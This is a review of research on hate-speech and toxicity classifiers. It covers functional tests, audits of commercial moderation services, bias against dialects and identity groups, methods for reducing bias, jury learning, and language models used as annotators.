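### Functional tests

A functional test checks how a classifier handles one specific kind of sentence. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 such tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it. Several interviewees had complained, for instance, that moderation systems penalise counter-speech, in which someone quotes or describes hate to oppose it.

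The researchers made most of the 3,728 sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five trained annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. They then tested Perspective and two copies of the language model BERT, one trained on the Davidson corpus and one on the Founta corpus. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classified correctly.

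| Kind of sentence | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Neutral statement that names a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |

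Perspective classified 76.6% of all the sentences correctly. This is only 7.8 percentage points better than labelling every sentence hateful, because 68.8% of them are hateful.

In the tests, the BERT models also protected some groups poorly. BERT trained on the Davidson corpus correctly classified 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with about 70% for each of the other six groups. BERT trained on the Founta corpus correctly classified only 37.1% of those about disabled people. Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

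Versions of the tests in other languages have revealed similar weaknesses. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native speakers adapted the tests to ten languages. A multilingual model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets had an F1 of 84.7 on Spanish tweets held back from training but 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. It recognised counter-speech that quotes hate in only 22.4% of the Portuguese cases and 10.3% of the Arabic ones.

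*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. F1 scores for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranged from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian, while those for DeepSeek's model ranged from 66.0 in Tagalog to 77.3 in Vietnamese. Models generally did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hate. In English, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that the language model Llama 3 misclassified 93.75% of HateCheck's examples of counter-speech that quotes hate and 70.7% of its examples of reclaimed slurs.

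Template sentences are short and unusually clear. HateCheck leaves out humour because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Its annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.93), whereas the Black, LGBTQ and women annotators recruited by Chance and colleagues barely agreed about real posts containing slurs. A classifier might therefore pass a functional test and still fail on the messier posts people write, though failing the test does show a real weakness.

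### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation services instead of building their own. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services in 2024 by sending them more than five million queries. The table gives the services' error rates on two of the four test datasets, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Most of the hate in Civil Comments is explicit, while SBIC emphasises stereotypes and implied insults.

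| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
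| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the hate in SBIC than in the other dataset. Google's service missed the least hate in both, but only by flagging at least half of the harmless posts. In a third dataset, ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

The Civil Comments results are probably optimistic. The researchers kept only comments that all annotators agreed on, which removed many of the hard cases. Jigsaw also had this dataset labelled according to Perspective's own guidelines, so Perspective had an advantage.

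Some of the errors come from the threshold rather than from the model's ability to rank posts. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% but missed 75.4% of the toxic posts while flagging 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more toxic posts. Hartmann and colleagues could not know what thresholds the services' customers choose, or what happens to a post after it is scored. Jigsaw discourages fully automatic removal, and some sites send uncertain cases to human reviewers.

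Human review can narrow or widen a gap between groups. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers restore 80% of group A's wrongly flagged posts but only half of group B's because they don't know group B's dialect. The share of harmless posts that stay down would be 1% for group A and 7.5% for group B, so a threefold difference would become more than sevenfold.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the automated filter on the streaming site Twitch, by sending more than 107,000 comments through channels the researchers had created. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, it blocked all of them. The test covered only the automated filter, so it does not show how many of the missed messages human moderators would have removed.

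### Changing only the identity term

An auditor can also run a paired test, which involves scoring a sentence, replacing one identity term with another and scoring it again. If "I had lunch with my gay neighbour" scores higher than "I had lunch with my straight neighbour", the changed word must have caused the difference. Unlike a comparison of error rates, this test does not depend on the test labels being right or the groups' posts being equally difficult to classify.

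Hartmann and colleagues compared moderation services' scores for 34 pairs of terms, using 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts from HateXplain. They subtracted the score for the marginalised group's term from the score for the dominant group's term, so a negative difference means the marginalised group's term scored higher. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

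Training data that ties identity terms to abuse may explain this pattern. In HateXplain, for example, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing the test's neutral identity terms as hate speech.

Swapping one group for another can also change a sentence's meaning, because a stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another. Dialect is even harder to swap, because turning a sentence from white-aligned English into AAE can change its grammar, spelling and tone as well as its words. Fluent speakers would need to write both versions and confirm that they mean the same thing.

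To find out why the services made errors, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and measures how the score changes. Two of them then read 928 wrongly flagged posts and 1,086 missed ones. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 15% to 27% of the wrongly flagged posts on four services, but only 6% on Perspective. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed posts. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky" and "health", also made the services more likely to miss hateful posts.

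The two readers judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6, and they could see which words SHAP had highlighted, which may have influenced their explanations.

### Queer speech and attacks on disabled people

Audits of how classifiers treat queer speech mostly find that they flag too much of it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on short posts containing LGBTQ slurs. When the writer belonged to the group that the slur refers to, no model had a precision above 0.4, so at least 60% of the posts each model flagged from these writers were harmless according to the gold labels.

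Classifiers differ in which queer users they harm most. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a dataset of queer slang and tests two toxicity classifiers. One gave its highest scores to gay men's slang and the other to bisexual women's. An auditor who combined all queer users into one group would have missed this difference. Both classifiers scored reclaimed slurs highest, but some other terms scored just as high.

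Error rates also do not measure how a removal affects the person who posted the content. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a scenario about moderating sexually explicit images. They pointed out that queer creators risk losing their livelihoods and, when the policy is opaque, cannot find out what triggered a removal or contest it.

For disabled people, the evidence points more towards missed abuse. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), toxicity classifiers gave comments that demean disabled people an average rating of 2.46, while disabled participants gave them 7.07. The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, since a classifier's score often estimates how many people would object to a comment, not how strongly. The classifiers also rated non-ableist comments lower than disabled people did, so part of the gap is not specific to ableism.

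*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in four large language models, which recognised vocabulary related to autism but often missed that a comment was demeaning. The models tended to match keywords, whereas human annotators considered the context, the speaker's identity and the likely effect. Relying on keywords can therefore lead a model to penalise reclaimed slurs and overlook polite insults.

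### Ordinary traffic and political speech

Half the posts in a typical audit may be hateful, but hate is so rare in ordinary traffic that most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. If Perspective had the same error rates on random tweets as on Civil Comments, and 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, as in *HateDay*, about six in seven of its flags would be wrong.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the classifiers' average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's English and multilingual tests but 9.4% on random tweets. Much of this difference arises because hate is far rarer in the random tweets, where random scores would achieve about 0.7%, compared with about 70% on HateCheck. The classifiers also confused offensive language with hate. On average, almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

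Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes, but they would have to read a lot of tweets. If they reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Reviewing 10% would find 70–90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, reviewing 10% would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day. Platforms have private models, user reports and information about accounts, so they may do better than these public systems.

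In the same study, hate against political groups was over-represented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples. This result concerns the targets of abuse and does not show whether classifiers treat left-wing and right-wing authors differently. An auditor could test that by swapping party names in otherwise identical posts.

The auditor would first have to decide whether political groups should be protected. *HateCheck* labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because it does not treat capitalists as a protected group, whereas *HateDay* includes political groups among the targets of hate. A classifier that ignored attacks on political groups would therefore be correct on these cases under *HateCheck*'s definition but wrong under *HateDay*'s.

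### Perspective API from launch to closure

Perspective, which Jigsaw developed with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched in 2017, has appeared in audits for most of its existence. Its early weaknesses went beyond identity terms. Kiritchenko and colleagues recount that in 2018, adding a positive word such as "love" to an offensive post was enough to make it misclassify the post. Use of the service grew anyway, and SalesTechStar's *Google's Jigsaw Announces Toxicity Reducing API Perspective* reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day.

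Jigsaw's work on identity terms seems to have had a lasting effect. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, neutral mentions of a group caused a much smaller share of Perspective's wrongful flags than of the other services'. But slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's wrongful flags, the highest share of any service. In most languages, Perspective was the best system that Tonneau and colleagues tested on random tweets, although its average precision was only 10.1% for English and 37.7% for French.

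These results are hard to combine into a precise history. Jigsaw updated the model periodically, and Hartmann and colleagues could find no published date or version number for the one they tested. Researchers also used different scores. Borkan and colleagues examined the "toxicity" score, while the HateCheck and *HateDay* tests used "identity attack", a narrower category.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Researchers will still be able to reanalyse scores they have saved, but they will not be able to score new sentences or repeat an old audit. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Websites that choose a replacement will need to test it on their own users' posts and at the threshold they intend to use, because Perspective's audit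 results will not apply to it.

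## Trials of methods for reducing bias

Developers who find that a classifier wrongly flags one group's posts more often than another's can change the training data, the way the model learns from it, or the scores at which the platform acts. They can also keep each annotator's labels separate and model the disagreement. Researchers have tried most of these methods on moderation data, but have usually tested them on posts from the same collection as the training data.

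### Adding harmless examples

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tried to correct a Jigsaw classifier that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, more than half of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a model could do well by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse.

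The team added harmless text containing the worst-affected terms until comments with each term were toxic no more often than comments in general. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. The added text consisted of 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless.

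Extra data of any kind might have helped, so the team also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 template sentences containing identity terms. To measure bias, they compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate:

sum of differences = total, over all terms, of |overall rate − rate for the term|

| Measure | Original data | Random additions | Targeted additions |
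|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences, false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of differences, false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The team listed 51 terms, and 51 rates cannot add up to more than 51, so the published totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 14.5 percentage points before the change and 10.4 points after it. The targeted passages removed more than a quarter of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy, and the control shows that the reduction came from the passages' content.

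The method depends on a list of words. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well for words with many uses, such as "white" and "black". A dialect is even harder to cover with a word list, because it consists of grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary.

### Filtering and relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several automatic methods for reducing dialect bias on 86,000 tweets from the Founta corpus. They counted both "abusive" and "hateful" tweets as toxic.

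Some of the remedies filter the data. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that superficial cues reveal those tweets' labels. Another method, DataMaps, tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's label during training, so that developers can keep only the "hard" tweets, where confidence stays low. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data with each method.

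Researchers also tried debiased training, which pairs two models. One receives only the suspected shortcut, such as the estimated probability that a tweet is in AAE, while the other receives the whole tweet. Because the first model already accounts for the shortcut, training encourages the full model to learn other features. The researchers then discard the shortcut model.

Neither approach helped much with dialect. The ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless AAE tweets in the test set. Debiased training lowered this to 16.1% and AFLite left it unchanged. Training on only the hard tweets lowered it to 13.7%, while training on a random third of the training tweets gave 16.7%.

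Reducing one bias could worsen another. Debiased training aimed at swear words cut the false positive rate for tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false positive rate for tweets that neutrally mentioned a minority group rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

Zhou and colleagues had more success changing the labels. They used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version of a tweet labelled toxic to be harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, and its F1 fell only from 92.3 to 91.6. Even that loss may not be real, since the test labels probably contain the same bias.

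Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them. They advise against using this procedure in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and can itself produce toxic text. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers instead. Another reason for caution is that the procedure only removed toxic labels from AAE tweets, which would make a classifier more lenient towards AAE even if the tweets were poorly chosen. The researchers did not report how much real abuse in AAE the new classifier missed.

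### Hiding dialect from the model

Relabelling is expensive when people do it, so Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, left the labels alone and tried to stop the model from using dialect. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the toxicity label from those numbers, and an adversary tries to predict the tweet's dialect from the same numbers. After some ordinary training, the system alternates between two steps:

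adversary: minimise the average of error(guessed dialect, estimated dialect)

encoder and classifier: minimise the average of α × error(predicted label, annotators' label) + (1 − α) × error(guessed dialect, 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means that the adversary cannot distinguish AAE from other English. The encoder therefore does best when its output can be used to predict the label but not the dialect. Xia and colleagues set α, the weight that balances these two aims, to 0.05.

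With training data from the Founta corpus, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the Davidson corpus, the share wrongly labelled offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The Davidson test set had only 49 AAE tweets without a toxic label, so the rise amounts to about two tweets.

The encoder never completely removed information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about ten percentage points on either corpus, and further training caused the classifier's accuracy to collapse. Removing information about dialect also removes much of the information about toxicity when AAE and the toxic label are as closely correlated as they are in these datasets.

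It is also questionable whether a classifier should be blind to dialect. In the labelling experiment by Sap and colleagues, telling annotators about a tweet's dialect made them less likely to call it offensive. A word that is friendly in AAE may be hostile elsewhere, and a model that cannot recognise the dialect cannot distinguish the two uses.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, over all examples. A small group has little influence on that average. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

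ordinary training: choose the model that minimises the average loss over all examples

group-robust training: choose the model that minimises max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ), where L₁ is the average loss in group 1, and so on

Suppose a dataset has 900 comments from one group and 100 from another. Model A misclassifies 2% of the larger group's comments and 40% of the smaller group's, while model B misclassifies 6% and 15%. If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training would select A, which misclassifies 5.8% of all comments compared with B's 6.9%. Group-robust training would select B, because its higher group error rate is 15%, compared with 40% for A.

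Group-robust training can fail with large neural networks because they can fit every training example almost perfectly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the loss is then close to zero in all groups, which leaves the method nothing to improve, even if the model still fails on new examples from a small group. In a test on hair colour in photographs, models trained with the ordinary and group-robust methods both classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. With training stopped early, before the network had memorised the examples, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for group-robust training and 25.0% for ordinary training.

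The gains on toxic comments have been smaller. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, includes 450,000 comments from Civil Comments. It divides the comments that mention any of eight identities, such as Muslims, into 16 overlapping groups, with one toxic and one harmless group for each identity.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
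|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and harmless comments shown equally often | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group-robust, with toxic and harmless comments as the groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |

Showing the model more toxic comments worked as well as group-robust training. Further dividing the comments by whether they mentioned Black people raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.0% at best.

These figures combine missed abuse with wrongful flags. The ordinary model did badly mainly on toxic comments, so much of the improvement came from catching more abuse. Even after group-robust training, the model wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7.4% of those that mentioned Christians. The improvement in these figures would therefore be of little use to a platform concerned about silencing discussion of race.

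### Separate thresholds

Developers can also keep the same model but set a different flagging threshold for each dialect. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in white-aligned English and 15% of those in AAE. Raising the threshold to 0.8 for AAE alone might reduce its rate to 5% without new data or retraining. But the platform would miss abusive AAE posts with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and other AAE speakers may be the targets of that abuse. Separate thresholds change which errors the platform makes without making the model better at telling harmless posts from abuse.

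To use a separate threshold for each group, a platform would have to know or guess each author's group. Many users are anonymous, and dialect estimates are a poor guide to race. Basing the threshold on the groups a post mentions would be easier, because software can detect identity terms fairly reliably. But anyone could then add a word to an abusive post to get the more lenient threshold, and it's unclear which threshold should apply to a post that mentions two groups. *WILDS* avoids measuring AUC within each group in its comparisons, because that would mean assuming that a classifier can use separate thresholds.

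The law is another obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin or sexual orientation, and a guess at either from someone's writing may count as such data. Treating users differently by race could also lead to discrimination claims, even if the aim were to equalise errors. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for job applicants of different races. The ban does not cover content moderation, but it shows that legislators have rejected a similar remedy in hiring.

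A classifier can abstain when it is unsure about a post and leave the decision to a human reviewer. However, *WILDS* cites research by Jones and colleagues which found that abstaining can further reduce a classifier's accuracy for minority groups. If the classifier is confident but wrong about posts in a dialect, it will not send them to reviewers.

### Learning from disagreement

All these methods assume that each post has one correct label. Researchers who doubt this have tried training on the annotators' separate answers.

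The simplest approach, which Perspective also uses, is to train on soft labels, the share of annotators who chose each answer. If a share p of annotators called a post toxic and the model predicts q, a common training objective is to minimise:

−p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

A model trained on soft labels does best by predicting the share of annotators who called a post toxic. If six of ten did, it learns to predict 0.6, whereas a majority label would push it towards 1. But a soft label of 0.3 is the same whether the toxic ratings came from people scattered across the pool or from every Black annotator in it.

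Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave their model one output per annotator. The outputs share one representation of the text, but each is trained on one person's labels. The developer can combine the predictions into a single decision or use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Röttger and colleagues note that such models have predicted even the single label merged from all the annotators' labels better than models trained on it directly.

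A model with a separate output for each annotator works poorly when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled a few posts. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) compared this design with models that receive each annotator's demographic profile. Their own model also learns which profiles tend to go with similar labels. They used two datasets, each with more than 2,000 annotators, many of whom had supplied about 20 or fewer labels for training. The table gives F1, out of 100, for predicting individual annotators' labels.

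| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| One output per annotator | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| Text and demographic profile | 68.7 | 61.6 |
| Text and learned similarities between profiles | 72.5 | 64.5 |

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement and finds a general move towards predicting groups' answers or the full spread of answers. The most successful models use partial pooling, which estimates how each annotator labels partly from the other annotators' labels. For example, an annotator might have called four of five posts toxic, while annotators in general call 40% of posts toxic. If the general rate is given the same weight as 20 labels, the estimated rate for this annotator is (4 + 0.4 × 20) / (5 + 20), or 48%. The estimate depends less on other annotators when a person has supplied more labels,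 so for someone who had called 80 of 100 posts toxic, it would be 73%.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted opinions count. Its model learns from Kumar and colleagues' survey, in which annotators rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The model uses the text, the individual annotator and the annotator's groups to predict ratings. The developer allocates the 12 seats on a jury, for instance six to women and six to men. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators from those groups in the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of their averages.

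Suppose a comment is a greeting that contains the n-word. The model predicts an average toxicity rating of 0.5 from Black annotators and 1.2 from the others, and an average above 1 counts as toxic.

| Black jurors | Other jurors | Jury's average rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.08 | Toxic |
| 3 | 9 | 1.03 | Toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | Not toxic |

Changing two of the 12 jury seats reverses the decision. The system can search for the smallest such change, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, so a developer can see how much a decision depends on the jury's composition. Juries with the same composition may still reach different decisions, especially about a word that Black annotators disagree about.

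The model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from the identities. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier's error was highest. Jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

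Gordon and colleagues also recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit communities and asked them to compose juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the share of non-white people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, but the study did not test whether the changed decisions were better for the people they would affect.

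### The dispute over modelling perspectives

Perspectivists argue that a majority vote is already a jury, but one nobody deliberately chose. In the jury learning dataset, 74% of the annotators were white, so a classifier trained on their merged labels mostly reflects white annotators' opinions. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test took account of annotators outside the majority. On this view, gold labels hide that many people would reject the classifier's decisions.

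One objection to perspectivism is that a platform has to remove a post or leave it up, even when people disagree about it. Röttger and colleagues add that a platform needs models that apply its own policy consistently, which descriptive labels cannot easily provide. A perspectivist can reply that a jury also produces a single decision, and that a platform could use the same jury for every post. But the jury predicts whether people would find a post toxic, not whether it breaks a published rule. Users therefore cannot look up how the 12 jurors would react before posting, as they could look up a ban on threats.

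This makes juries a poor fit for precise rules. They are more useful for rules that rely on the reader's judgement, such as a ban on "demeaning" language, or for finding out which draft rules will divide a platform's users. Gordon and colleagues also propose varying a jury's composition by topic, for example by having more women judge misogynistic comments. That could bring in relevant knowledge, but the same sentence might then get different decisions in different discussions.

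Someone must also choose the jury, and a developer could pick one that gives the answers the company wants. Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already depends on a choice of annotators, and that an explicit choice is easier to challenge. They describe a community agreeing on a jury. The reply is convincing only if the platform publishes the jury's composition and lets users contest it, because an undisclosed jury would be no more accountable than an undisclosed majority of annotators.

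The votes in jury learning are also only predictions, and the annotators never see the post. Xu and Jurgens warn that models with few examples from a group may reproduce stereotypes about it. They cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, so some of what looks like a personal perspective is chance. Jury learning reduces the danger of stereotyping by modelling individuals, but for small groups it still has to rely heavily on other people's labels.

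### When fairness measures conflict

Xu and Jurgens find that most evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without specifying which result would be fair. That question is hard to avoid because closing one gap can create another.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in each of two groups. In group A, 10% of posts break the rules, compared with 2% in group B. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts from each group.

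| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 20 |
| Violations caught | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flagged posts | 125 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 25% |

The error rates are equal, but three quarters of the flags against group B are wrong. In general, if a share v of posts violate the rules, the classifier catches a share c of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest:

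share of flags that are correct = v × c / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

If c and f are the same in both groups but v differs, the share of correct flags also differs, unless the classifier flags no harmless posts. To make 64% of the flags correct in group B while still catching 16 violations, the classifier could flag only nine harmless posts, or 0.9%. Harmless posts in group A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Flagging the same share of both groups' posts would be worse, because at least 105 of the 125 flags in group B would be wrong.

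The choice of measure should depend on what a flag does. If a flag removes a post, equal false positive rates mean that harmless posts from both groups are equally likely to be removed. If it only sends the post to a reviewer, the share of correct flags may matter more, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms from one group may stop looking carefully. Dixon and colleagues give an example in which a bias has the opposite effect. If a site reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may be published sooner than others.

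Equal false positive rates don't prove that a classifier is fair. *WILDS* notes that comments may be harder to classify for some groups than for others, so applying the same standard to every group can produce unequal error rates. Estimates of how often each group breaks the rules also come from labels, so labels biased against a group would make it look more abusive than it is.

### Which gains survive on new data

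Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers again on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so they compared how often each classifier flagged tweets from the two racial groups and assumed that both groups were equally likely to write toxic tweets.

| Method | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Gap in percentage points |
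|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Random third of the data | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| Hard tweets only | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| AFLite | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| Debiased training for dialect | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Relabelling | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Keeping only the hard tweets, the best automatic method on the original test set, left this gap almost unchanged. Debiased training did no better than discarding a random two thirds of the data. Relabelling narrowed the gap by about a third, the best result in the trial. If African American authors' share of the tweets matched their share of the survey's participants, they wrote about 1,100 tweets, and relabelling spared only about 22 of those. The result favours better labels over automatic debiasing, but it needs repeating on a larger sample.

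Xia and colleagues' method had mixed results in a similar test on 20,000 tweets from a corpus associated with African American users, all of which they assumed to be harmless. With Founta training data, hiding dialect reduced the share labelled abusive from 16.4% to 14.3%, about two thirds of the improvement on the original test set. With the Davidson corpus, the share labelled offensive rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%. This sample is much too large for chance results on two tweets to explain the failure. A more likely cause is that annotators had labelled 97% of that corpus's AAE tweets toxic, which left the model almost no non-toxic AAE to learn from.

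The gains from group-robust training depend on how developers define the groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) retested several methods on the same Civil Comments data after adding groups for comments that mention two identities, which raised the number of groups from 16 to 72. Worst-group accuracy fell for every method, including group-robust training. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still compares methods on the original 16 groups, so a good score there is little evidence of how well a method handles comments about, for example, Black women.

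Dixon and colleagues did not test their identity terms in real comments. Borkan and colleagues later found that a newer version of Perspective improved less on real comments than on templates, but other changes to the model could have contributed, so this comparison does not show whether adding harmless examples helps. Developers can try the method easily, but they should measure the result on real posts.

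Predicting labels from new annotators is a harder test for models of disagreement than predicting labels for new posts. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the texts in their training and test sets separate, but nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test set had also labelled training data. A model can then use a detailed demographic profile to identify an individual annotator, as Orlikowski and colleagues found when their model's gains disappeared for new annotators. Jury learning likewise draws its jurors from the annotators who labelled its training data. A platform that wanted a jury of its own users would first have to persuade some of them to label posts.

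## Language models as annotators and moderators

Large language models can help make up for the shortage of annotators. A team can have one label thousands of posts, then train a small classifier on those labels to handle the daily work. The language model's mistakes then reach users through the classifier's training data. Alternatively, the team can use policy prompting, which means giving the language model a policy and having it judge each post directly. Its mistakes then affect users immediately, but the team can try to correct them by editing the policy.

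### Training a classifier on a model's labels

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and model labels for detecting hostility to immigrants. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model, Llama 3.3, to find the 25,974 that were about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. For evaluation, the researchers used the 1,200 comments that had labels from several workers, and for training, the other 3,800, which had one label each. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, labelled all 25,974 comments.

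People and models answered the same two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. An early pilot used a single combined question, and the annotators' kappa was only 0.175. With two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.43 and 0.49.

The researchers then trained four small language models on each set of labels. The table shows the average F1 (out of 100) across the two labels for two of these models, ModernGBERT and German BERT.

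| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT | German BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 77.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Run on own hardware | 74.8 | 73.9 |

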